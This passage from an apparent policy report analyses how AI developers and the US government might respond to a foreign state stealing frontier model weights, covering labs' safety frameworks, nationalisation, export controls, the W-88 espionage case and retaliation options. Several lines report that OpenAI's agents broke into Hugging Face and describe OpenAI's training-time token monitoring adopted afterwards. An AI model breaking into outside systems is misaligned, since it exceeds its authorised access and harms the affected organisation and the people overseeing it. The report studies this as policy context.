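*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced monitoring that checks every token its most capable models process during some kinds of training. The monitoring aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes and uses about 20 per cent extra computing power. If computing power is the only constraint, a training run that takes 12 weeks with the monitoring would take 10 without it. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated the model's abilities. Dropping the monitoring would risk repeating that mistake for a gain of only two weeks.

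Pauses take up more time. Besides delaying its largest run, OpenAI had stopped about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release. After a theft, a developer might save more time by cancelling a long pause than through any gain in efficiency. The decision to cancel would matter most if the theft came just after a worrying test result, when the developer was about to stop and investigate.

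Shortening the tests before a public release would help restore the lead only if those tests were also delaying internal use. A developer can use a new model in its own research before customers get it, and the thief is competing with the best model the developer has, released or not. Cutting three months of tests to three weeks would mainly bring in revenue sooner and expose the public to more risk.

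### Rivals at home

A developer in the United States already has several competitors no more than a few months behind. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, only the nearest rival affects the leader's safety. If the victim in the earlier example had a domestic competitor just 0.1 behind, its safety would be 0.2 before any theft. A foreign thief that drew level would reduce it to zero, raising the chance of disaster from 80 to 100 per cent, rather than from 20 to 100 as in the earlier example. If two domestic companies were already tied for the lead, the theft would not raise the chance of disaster.

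This comparison probably understates the effect of a theft, since every team in the model has the same enmity. An American company might not mind much if another American company won. A hostile state has more reason to overtake the leader, and the leader's employees and government have more reason to fear it. A theft could also change the minds of people inside the company who had resisted commercial pressure.

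There is good evidence that competition between companies already affects safety. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告* (2026) describes an essay in which Google DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan criticised a decline in how easily people could follow the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They warned that competitive pressure may weaken companies' incentive to make reasoning easier to follow. Shah and Dragan work for a competitor of OpenAI, but their warning also applies to their own company.

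Some AI leaders say they would rather slow down together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the release of frontier models without completely stopping research, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called the idea worth considering. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, written after the Hugging Face intrusion, backed "pacing the frontier" through government incentives and collective action by developers.

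A theft would make such an arrangement harder to keep. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms whose progress creates a shared risk of disaster. When that risk is high compared with profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the firms cannot observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition, in which each carries on and waits for the others to give up first. American companies can watch one another's products, hiring and data centres, but they would know very little about what a foreign intelligence service was doing with a secret copy.

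### What the companies' own rules allow

The three leading American developers each publish a framework listing the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply. All three make some precautions depend on what other developers do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers cases where another developer builds or releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm that such a scenario has occurred", it may lower its own requirements in that area. To do so, it must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 but was still applying it on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the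 framework's highest risk level.

Google DeepMind takes other companies' models into account when it decides whether a release is safe enough. It reasons that if similarly capable models with few safeguards are publicly available, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It applies similar reasoning to security, and may recommend less protection for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security.

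Anthropic used to have the strictest rule. Since 2023 it had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The promise did not depend on what competitors did. Anthropic dropped it on 24 February 2026. One executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

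The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 gives a fuller reason. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely nevertheless believed it had broken its commitments.

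The new policy contains a narrower promise to delay, which covers "highly capable" models, roughly those that can replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic also promises that if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match their precautions, and delay if it has to.

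### Would a theft trigger these clauses?

A secret theft would fit OpenAI's clause badly. A state that copies a model has neither developed nor released one in the ordinary sense, although OpenAI could argue that the state becomes a developer once it modifies the copy. Rigorous confirmation would be difficult if the evidence came from an informant, and a public announcement would reveal to the thief what OpenAI knew. The condition about overall risk is another obstacle. A rival state's private copy gives ordinary criminals no access, so weakening the safeguards on OpenAI's public service would add a new danger. The requirement to remain more protective than the other developer would barely restrain OpenAI, because a thief may remove every safeguard it can.

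Google DeepMind's reasoning about releases would not apply either while the thief kept the model secret, because it refers to publicly available models. It would apply if the thief published the weights. The framework's security rules are less clear. They allow Google DeepMind to accept a level of protection that matches what others apply to similar models, and they do not explicitly require those models to be public. Someone inside the company could argue that guarding a model a rival already has is pointless, but other states and criminals might still want it.

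A theft could most easily end Anthropic's promise, because that promise depends on the company having a significant lead. Anthropic could hardly claim one if it believed that a rival state had its most capable model and enough chips to use it. Its separate promise to match careful competitors would not apply either, because it requires strong evidence that all of them can show the risk is contained, and a state hiding a stolen model would offer none. Anthropic could still choose to delay, and it says in its policy that it would strongly consider a pause even when neither promise applies.

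These clauses release a developer from promises to be careful, but they don't require it to hurry. Whether it does depends on its leaders, its government and how afraid they are. The clauses also set very different standards of proof. OpenAI would have to confirm the facts and announce its decision, whereas Anthropic's promise to delay ends when the company stops believing it has a lead, so a false alarm that lasted a few weeks could be enough to end it.

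## Would the government take over the labs or lock them down?

Under their own rules, developers decide how to respond to a theft, but a government that believed a rival state had the country's best model might take over that decision. It could lock down a lab or, at the extreme, take ownership of it. American law already allows the milder measures, but the strongest would probably need a new act of Congress.

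| Measure, from mildest to strongest | Legal power that might support it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Security conditions in contracts | The government's freedom to choose its suppliers | A company can turn the contract down |
| Clearances and embedded officers | Classification rules, invention secrecy orders | Neither reaches most of a private company's secrets |
| Binding security standards | Export control, emergency economic powers | Both mainly cover dealings with foreigners |
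| Directed use of computing power | Defense Production Act | Presidents have rarely used this part of the act |
| Merger of laboratories | Voluntary agreements under the same act | The companies must consent |
| Public ownership | A new act of Congress | The government must pay the owners |

### Contracts and clearances

The Defense Department is already a large customer for AI. In May 2026 it announced agreements to use eight leading companies' systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). After a theft, it could refuse to renew those agreements unless the companies protected their weights better.

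A company could reject the new terms and keep selling to everyone else, but the government can penalize it for refusing. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The dispute ended with the department designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*

The government could also ask a laboratory to accept intelligence officers on site and to give sensitive jobs only to people with security clearances. Investigators would check each person's finances, history and foreign ties, which can take months. Foreign citizens generally cannot get a clearance. A developer whose weights had just been stolen might welcome the help. If it did not, officials could not simply classify its weights, because American classification rules cover only information that the government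 owns, produces or controls. Congress made an exception for atomic energy in 1946 and could make another for AI.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials can order a private inventor to keep an invention secret, but only if the inventor has applied for a patent. They can renew the order each year. Developers protect weights and training methods by keeping them secret, so there is usually no patent application for such an order to cover.

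### Export control

Export control gives the government a faster way to bind a company without its agreement. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in a confidential letter to deny foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from all users, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. By the end of June, the department had authorised release to specific trusted partners.

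The letter had a doubtful legal basis. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to every foreign national. The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the user never receives the weights and it had previously classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June.

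The government would have a stronger legal case after a weight theft, because it would worry most about people who handle the weights. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, giving someone access to weights probably counts as releasing controlled technology. Commerce could therefore bar a developer's foreign staff from the weights overnight, and might require better security as a condition of each licence. The same rules would be harder to use against a careless or disloyal American employee.

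Emergency economic powers have a similar limit. Once the president has declared an emergency, a 1977 law lets him block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, so he might be able to stop a developer from taking foreign investment or serving foreign customers. But the law exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model and its outputs.

### The Defense Production Act

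Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to organise industry for the Korean War. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the Act contains two powers to compel companies. The government often uses the first, which puts its orders ahead of all others. The second lets the president force a company to accept a contract and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. Officials used it to ration copper and aluminium in the 1950s and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but have otherwise barely used it.

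After a theft, the president might order cloud companies to move computing power from their customers to the victim's next training run. This would amount to rationing chips. To ration a material, the president would have to find that it was scarce and essential to defence, and that he could not meet defence needs without disrupting the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Advanced chips might well meet this test.

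It is less clear whether the act lets the government order a company to make something new. During the February dispute, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic. Rozenshtein thought the government had a plausible argument for removing the limits in Anthropic's contract, because the model would stay the same, but a weaker argument for making the company retrain it. Warren and Kim objected in *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA* that Congress had written the act for emergencies and national security. An order to rebuild a lab's networks to keep out foreign spies would also raise the question of whether the act covers new work, but its purpose would be much closer to what Congress intended.

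A third part of the act lets the government demand information. President Biden used it to order developers to report on their training runs, safety tests and weights. President Trump later revoked that order, but he could issue a similar one to find out how well every lab guards its models.

Most of the Defense Production Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. Congress presumably extended them, because on 8 October the government announced up to $150 million for oil refineries under the act (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). Congress had let the powers lapse for several weeks in late 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. In April a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would limit compulsory orders to declared emergencies and disasters. The bill would barely restrain a president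 who had just learned of a weight theft, because he could declare an emergency the same day.

### The steel mills and the limits of seizure

A president who tried to seize a laboratory on his own authority would face the precedent set by *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea and steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The owners sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that Truman could not seize the mills without authority from Congress. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when he acts against its will. In 1947, Congress had rejected a proposal to let the government seize plants to settle labour disputes.

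The Defense Production Act then included a power to requisition property, but Truman's lawyers considered its procedures too slow for the crisis, and Congress let the power expire in 1953. The Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory military order. Congress wrote that law with factories in mind, and it is unclear how it would apply to a company that trains AI models.

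A president cannot order private companies to merge, but the Defense Production Act allows companies to make voluntary agreements for national defence. These agreements can protect them from antitrust suits. Developers frightened by a theft could use one to pool their chips and research, if they were willing to share with their competitors.

Congress could remove most of these obstacles with a new law. The government would still have to compensate the owners, because the Fifth Amendment forbids taking private property for public use without payment. Even if the government bought the company, its staff could resign. jhallard raises the problem of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have never written down. If the government drove those people away, it would own weights that its rival also had, and it would have fewer people able to build the next model.

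### Who expects a takeover?

The best-known prediction of a takeover is in *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build superhuman AI. The companies would join more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site. He argued that a start-up could not protect such work from Chinese spies.

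*Soft nationalization* predicts that officials will gradually gain control of the labs through a choice of many policy tools, while the companies stay in private hands. It argues that a single government project is unlikely for legal, political and practical reasons, given the industry's more than a trillion dollars of private funding and tens of thousands of participants.

So far events fit this second prediction better. In 2026 the government threatened one developer with compulsory orders, blacklisted it and restricted its models through export control, without owning any of it. But no confirmed weight theft has tested either prediction. A theft would strengthen Aschenbrenner's argument about spies and could change what Congress is willing to do.

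Others argue that a takeover would be a mistake. In 2024 researchers at Forethought, an organisation in Oxford that studies the transition to advanced AI, asked whether the West should have just one project to build human-level AI. They thought it unclear whether merging the laboratories would reduce racing or theft. A single project could end the competition between American companies but might alarm China more. It could also afford better security, though it would be a more tempting target. Their main objection was that it would concentrate power, because whoever controlled the only advanced AI would face no competitor and have little need for anyone else's cooperation.

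By mid-2026, politicians and executives were already debating nationalisation for reasons unrelated to theft. Alex Karp, chief executive of the military software company Palantir, had been telling other executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized", and he connected the risk to companies blaming AI for layoffs (Fortune, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own part of the companies, and Trump was considering public stakes too. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, called Sanders's proposal a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026). In August, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposed turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if investors abandoned them. After a theft, people worried about security could join those who already wanted public ownership for economic reasons.

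### Policy in December 2026

The administration's formal policy relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company promised to monitor what its models can do, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. Trump called the accord morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

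In early December, the companies agreed to set up the internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a first board committee review by the end of January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

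The accord mainly concerns what the models might do, such as helping someone make a weapon or breaking into computers on their own. None of its four layers specifically requires a company to keep a foreign state from copying its weights. But the accord would give the government a place to start after a theft, because the companies would already have auditors and regular meetings with officials. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that handles the accord, and he could ask the companies to cover weight security as well.

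An executive order of 2 June had already set up a more secretive, voluntary process that gives the government early access to frontier models so it can review them. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) complained that the rules for this process were confidential and asked Trump to publish them.

### The stolen warhead design

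In 1999, the United States locked down an important laboratory after the public learned that China might have stolen the design of the W-88, the most advanced small American nuclear warhead, which was carried on submarine missiles. Unlike the atomic spying of the 1940s, this case involved a rival that was far behind and likely to stay behind.

American intelligence discovered the problem in 1995, when it obtained a secret 1988 Chinese document that described some of the warhead's features. The FBI began an investigation that September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. It concentrated on the Los Alamos laboratory and eventually on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist there. Officials briefed the White House in 1996. According to the Wisconsin Project (2017), Lee kept his classified job until March 1999, when the laboratory dismissed him after he failed a lie detector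 test and refused to cooperate.

By then the press had the story. In May 1999 a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen classified information on the W-88 and six other warheads. In June a presidential advisory board called the Energy Department, which ran the laboratories, a "dysfunctional bureaucracy." Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration in September, a partly independent agency within the department that would take over the weapons laboratories the following March. The government had suspected the theft for nearly four years, but most of the lockdown followed within nine months of the first news reports. If officials kept a weight theft secret, they might likewise investigate it quietly and face pressure for drastic measures only after a leak.

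How much China gained remained in dispute. The intelligence agencies concluded in April 1999 that espionage had "probably accelerated" China's work on future nuclear weapons. President Bill Clinton stressed that China had fewer than two dozen long-range nuclear weapons and the United States more than 6,000. *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a critique by scholars at Stanford, faulted the Cox committee's use of evidence and included the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky's examination of the claims of theft. Outsiders could not settle the question, partly because American intelligence and law enforcement agencies had kept some of the committee's findings classified, according to a note on the Arms Control Association's *Cox Report Overview*.

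In December 1999 prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling information about nuclear weapons, but never with spying. He spent nine months in jail without bail. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, for copying files, and the judge apologised to him. The FBI had decided that its original inquiry was too narrow, and by 2000 the search had moved to the Defense Department and its contractors. The government had made Los Alamos and one of its scientists the centre of the scandal without establishing that the warhead's secrets had leaked from there.

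The Energy Department also began giving polygraph tests to many more of its staff, but by 2000 it still had not persuaded the laboratories to accept them. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences showed in 2002 why the tests work badly for screening. If 10 of 10,000 employees are spies and examiners set the test to catch eight of them, about 1,600 innocent people will fail too. Only one in 200 of those who fail is a spy, and the laboratory has to investigate or remove the rest. An AI developer that screened its staff after a theft would have the same difficulty, with a smaller workforce and less time.

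In June 2000 Los Alamos learned that two hard drives containing nuclear secrets, later found behind a photocopier, had been missing for at least 24 days. Baker and Hamilton (2000) reviewed the incident for the government in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* and wrote that its most worrying known consequence was a "devastating effect on the morale and productivity" of the laboratory. They wanted the Department of Energy to end its "zero tolerance" policy so that staff could report mistakes without fear. Such a policy gives an employee who notices a missing drive or a strange file transfer a reason to keep quiet, so a lockdown that includes one can delay the discovery of the next theft.

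In a passage of their report quoted by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), Baker and Hamilton also blamed the low morale on Lee's treatment and a recent fire that had reached the laboratory. They believed that Los Alamos had, on the whole, managed the tension between science and secrecy well for decades. This suggests that scientists can work productively under strict rules they accept, and that much of the harm came from sudden rules and public suspicion, both of which a theft of weights would bring.

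The affair also hurt recruitment. In 2000 two associations of Asian American academics urged Asian American scientists not to apply to the national laboratories. AI companies would be more vulnerable to a similar boycott. MacroPolo, an American think tank on China's economy, found that in 2022 about 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had first degrees from China, slightly more than had first degrees from the United States.

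The Commission on Science and Security, which reported to the energy secretary in 2002, looked for ways to improve security without weakening research. The new agency outlasted the scandal, but in 2014 a panel appointed by Congress judged the experiment with partial independence a failure. Nobody seems to have responded to the W-88 affair by building warheads faster, as there was little reason to with such a large American lead.

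### Slower work and fewer thefts

Whether a lockdown helps the victim keep its lead depends on how much it slows research and how many later thefts it prevents. In the earlier example, a theft cuts an eight-month lead to zero. If the stolen model does not speed up the thief's own research and there is no second theft, after a year the lead is back to eight months. If a lockdown slows the victim's research by a quarter, the victim makes only nine months' progress in that year, and the lead recovers to only five months.

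If the thief succeeds again at the end of the year, the lead is zero with or without the lockdown. Suppose the chance of that is 70 per cent without the lockdown and 20 per cent with it. The expected lead is then 2.4 months without the lockdown and 4 months with it, and the lockdown would be worthwhile unless it slowed research by more than about 40 per cent. If the chance of a second theft without the lockdown were only 40 per cent, the lockdown would not be worthwhile if it slowed research by more than about 17 per cent.

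These calculations assume that only the lead matters. A slower victim could reduce the danger of a race if the thief slowed down too, but a thief without such restrictions would have no reason to. If the victim's leaders saw the lockdown shrinking their lead, they might cut safety tests to make up time.

### Fewer racers and a more hostile race

Merging labs would reduce the number of domestic competitors. In the earlier example from the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a close domestic competitor limited the leader's safety to 0.2. If the government merged the two companies before any theft, the nearest rival would be the foreign company, and safety could rise to 0.8.

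A merger after a theft would help less, because the thief would already have caught up. Suppose pooling the two companies' chips and staff puts the merged laboratory 0.2 ahead of the thief. As before, a gap of that size lowers the chance of disaster from 100 to 60 per cent. But if the takeover doubles the enmity between the two states from 0.5 to 1, safety in the model drops to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises back to 80 per cent, which undoes half the merger's benefit.

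Closer government involvement in the laboratories is likely to increase hostility. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that if Washington treats frontier AI only as something to deny China, Beijing will see every tie between a laboratory and the American government as evidence of containment. Both governments would then feel pressure to strengthen ties with their own laboratories. A laboratory full of intelligence officers would also look like a military target, and its managers would answer to people whose job is to prepare for war with the state that stole the weights.

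Secrecy would make it harder for people to raise concerns about the models. Outside researchers could no longer test them or publish findings, and an employee who thought a training run was dangerous could face prosecution for saying so in public. In August 2026 the leading American developers were still publishing accounts of their failures, as OpenAI did after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Under a lockdown, the government might classify a report like that, and other labs would have to discover the same problems themselves.

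A government could get much of the protection without most of this harm if it limited the lockdown to the weights. A developer can restrict who can copy the weights and monitor every attempt to move them, while its researchers keep discussing safety with each other and with outsiders. This would do little to protect algorithmic secrets, so officials would have a stronger reason to lock down the whole laboratory if investigators found that the thief had also taken those.

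## Would the government retaliate?

A lockdown protects the next model but doesn't punish the state that stole the weights, so the government might also want to retaliate. However, governments usually try to catch foreign spies and complain about them, and seldom treat spying as an attack.

### Why governments tolerate spying

In 2015 American officials discovered that hackers had copied records on about 21.5 million people from the government's personnel office, including background checks on people with security clearances. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect. He also said "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did", and that American spies would not have hesitated to do the same. The government announced no sanctions over the theft. No general treaty forbids spying in peacetime, and a state that punished it severely would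 invite the same treatment for its own spies.

The United States accepts spying for national security but has tried to establish that states should not steal secrets to help their companies. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would do so. Weight theft could fall into either category, because the weights belong to a company and are very valuable commercially, but a state might want them mainly for its armed forces. The state that stole them could therefore describe the theft as ordinary intelligence work, even if the victim considered it a breach of the agreement.

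Officials might also see weights as different from other secrets because a stolen model can do work. The personnel records gave China information, but someone who stole a model could have thousands of copies of it hacking or doing research within days. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) ranks hostile acts between AI powers and puts the theft of weights one step above ordinary espionage, next to covert attacks that spoil a rival's training runs.

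Some American strategists want the United States to keep the option of stealing AI models. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the think tank CNAS, recommends that the country prepare to steal or reverse engineer artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks) if China gets it first. A president who called weight theft an act of war would be condemning something US agencies might soon want to do.

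### Punishing the thief or spoiling the copy

The government has a brief chance to undo a theft, because intruders often send stolen data through computers in other countries before moving it home. If intelligence agencies reached such a computer before the weights had moved on, they could delete the stolen copy. In January 2010 the *New York Times* reported that Google's engineers, hunting the Aurora intruders, had got into a computer in Taiwan that they suspected was a source of the attacks. A developer that did this today would risk breaking American law, which makes no exception for companies chasing their own data. The developer would therefore need to bring in the government within days or even hours.

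Once the file is safely in the rival's hands, retaliation can only punish the thief or make the copy less useful.

| Measure | Effect on the stolen copy | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Indictments | None | Five Chinese officers, 2014 |
| Sanctions and expulsions | None | Russia, 2021 |
| Denial of chips | Limits how many copies the thief can run and how fast it can train successors | Fujian Jinhua, 2018 |
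| Covert sabotage | Delays the thief's work or makes it distrust what it stole | Stuxnet, around 2009 |
| Strikes on data centres | Destroy chips, but not other copies of the file | Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 |

In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking companies such as Westinghouse and US Steel. None of the five has stood trial, and China withdrew from a joint working group on cyber issues in protest. Prosecutions occasionally succeed. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who tried to steal jet engine technology from General Electric, travelled to Belgium in 2018, where police arrested him. An American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022. But a trial makes the evidence public, which could expose an informant.

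Sanctions are quicker to impose but may not change hackers' behavior much. In April 2021, four months after the discovery of the SolarWinds hack, the United States expelled ten Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions on six Russian technology companies. That October, Microsoft reported that the same hackers had targeted more than 140 technology resellers since May and had broken into as many as 14. China can do more than Russia to hurt the American economy in return. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that Washington had shelved a plan to punish China's Ministry of State Security for hacking American telephone networks, in order to protect the trade truce.

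Denying the thief what it needs to use the stolen technology has a better record. In 2018 the Commerce Department put the Chinese memory chip maker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List, while the Justice Department accused it of using secrets stolen from the American company Micron. Jinhua depended on American manufacturing equipment, and within months it had stopped production. In 2024 a judge acquitted it of the theft for lack of evidence, which shows that restricting a company is much easier than convicting it. The US could restrict chips in the same way after a weight theft, and the November 2026 rule on remote access shows that Washington is still looking for ways to do so. But China could keep using the chips it already has, and its government could prioritize running the stolen model on them. A chip ban would therefore slow the development of later models more than the use of the stolen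 one.

Covert sabotage can cause delay, though perhaps not for long. Stuxnet, a computer program that researchers and journalists attribute to the United States and Israel, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin until they broke. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. In 2012, hackers whom American officials linked to Iran wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and others disrupted the websites of American banks.

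A physical strike would be the most dangerous choice and might still fail. Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq had only been drifting towards a nuclear weapon until the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a secret and much more determined programme. US officials under Kennedy and Johnson studied strikes on China's nuclear sites but decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb the following month. China now has hundreds of nuclear warheads, so the case for holding back is far stronger.

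Whether the victim punishes the thief or denies it the means to use the copy also matters for safety. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, safety is the lead divided by enmity. A victim that keeps a lead of 0.2 after the theft, with enmity at 0.5, has a safety of 0.4 and faces a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If sanctions raise enmity to 0.8 without slowing the thief, safety drops to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75 per cent. If a chip ban raises enmity by the same amount but doubles the lead to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent. These figures leave out the main argument for punishment, which is that it might discourage the next theft.

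### How often cyber operations escalate

Retaliation could also start a cycle of escalating attacks, but the record of cyber conflict is fairly reassuring. *The dynamics of cyber conflict between rival antagonists, 2001–11* (Valeriano and Maness) found that only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states had fought each other in cyberspace at all, and mostly at a low level. *Cyber Strategy* (Valeriano, Jensen and Maness, 2018) found that states usually answered a cyber operation with something similar or milder, or did not respond.

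The same research suggests that hacking the thief is unlikely to make it back down. Valeriano and Jensen counted 272 cyber operations between rivals from 2000 to 2016, and only 11 of them, or 4 per cent, seemed to produce even a temporary political concession.

A weight theft may not follow this pattern. *Cyber Wargaming* suggests that states may have avoided escalation because most operations did limited damage. If so, the data are a poor guide to how a country would respond to an operation that removes its lead in its most important technology. The counts also include only operations that became public.

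AI may also be making more damaging cyberattacks possible. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that cyber operations have rarely had broad, lasting effects, mainly because attackers never had enough experts. AI agents can do much of the experts' work. A thief with a stolen frontier model would have this help, so the victim might expect the thief to respond to retaliation more harshly than past cases suggest.

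The government's response would depend heavily on its relations with the other country at the time. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that in quiet times, a government can ease tensions by responding with a cyberattack instead of troops. When war already looks likely, however, the same capabilities can tempt a government to strike before it loses the advantage of surprise. A weight theft discovered during a crisis over Taiwan would therefore be much more dangerous than one discovered in an ordinary year.

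### Three wargames about deadly cyberattacks

Nobody has published a wargame in which players respond to a confirmed theft of frontier weights by a rival state. The nearest evidence on how American officials might retaliate comes from three games about destructive cyberattacks, run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. In these games, described in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, 2025), experts from government, industry and universities played members of the cabinet. They received a scenario, debated a response, and at the end voted on whether the United States was at war.

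| Suspected attacker | Target | Deaths | Confidence about the attacker | Players who said "at war" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Electricity grid in winter | A few, indirect | Very low | 6 of 10 |
| China | Water plant in Chicago | Tens | Low | 9 of 11 |
| Iran | Hoover Dam | Thousands | High | 8 of 9 |

Doubt about who the attacker was made the players respond more slowly and tentatively. In the Russia game, one security company blamed the Russian government and another blamed activists, while the NSA had reached no conclusion. Some players wanted to accuse Moscow anyway, because waiting might look weak. Others refused to act without proof, partly because they would have to convince allies. "We are not sure who to impose costs against," one said. Players in the China game had doubts too, but most dropped them because China was blockading Taiwan at the same time. They mentioned Taiwan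 50 times and Chicago 11 times.

The players also found their options disappointing. Those playing the intelligence chiefs warned that a cyberattack on Russian infrastructure would take weeks to prepare. New sanctions on Russia and Iran would add little to existing ones, and sanctions on China would hurt Americans too. Only a quarter of the players in the China game proposed any economic measure in their written answers. All three groups wanted to respond at least in cyberspace, but doubted it would deter anyone.

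Military force was popular only against Iran. Players called for air strikes and for sinking its navy. Harding and colleagues point out that Iran was the weakest opponent and had also killed the most people, so the games cannot show whether its weakness or the death toll mattered more. They are wary of drawing broad conclusions from three games and would like to run 30 or 40.

A weight theft would kill nobody, at least at first, so a real cabinet would probably hesitate more over it than the players did over attacks that had already cost lives. Several players also wanted a response that the American public could see. If the public did not know about the theft, the government would not face that pressure and could respond covertly or not at all. But the players did not have to consider that waiting might let the attacker overtake the United States for good. A cabinet that believed this about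 a stolen model might take risks that no player in the Russia game would accept.

### Making the threat in advance

The confusion in the games is one argument for deciding on a response before a theft happens. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls the lack of such a policy a significant gap in American strategy. It recommends committing to specific responses to weight theft, including economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences. Officials would work from a detailed, mostly classified plan, and the government would publish a short, deliberately less specific statement to warn potential thieves.

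Rivals have reason to doubt American warnings. According to an earlier part of the CSIS playbook, anyone judging by past American responses would have to assume that the country has few real red lines in cyberspace. Ferren, Segal and Doshi agree in *The Cyber Gap* (2026) that the United States lacks a credible deterrent against Chinese hacking, and they want Washington to start punishing it. The delay in carrying out the threat of Entity List designations over distillation has probably made American warnings less credible.

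A threat to respond by hacking is particularly hard to make believable because demonstrating a cyber weapon, unlike testing a missile, can make it less useful. War on the Rocks notes that the target can find and patch the flaw the weapon depends on. Sanctions and chip bans do not have this problem, which is a good reason to base public threats on them.

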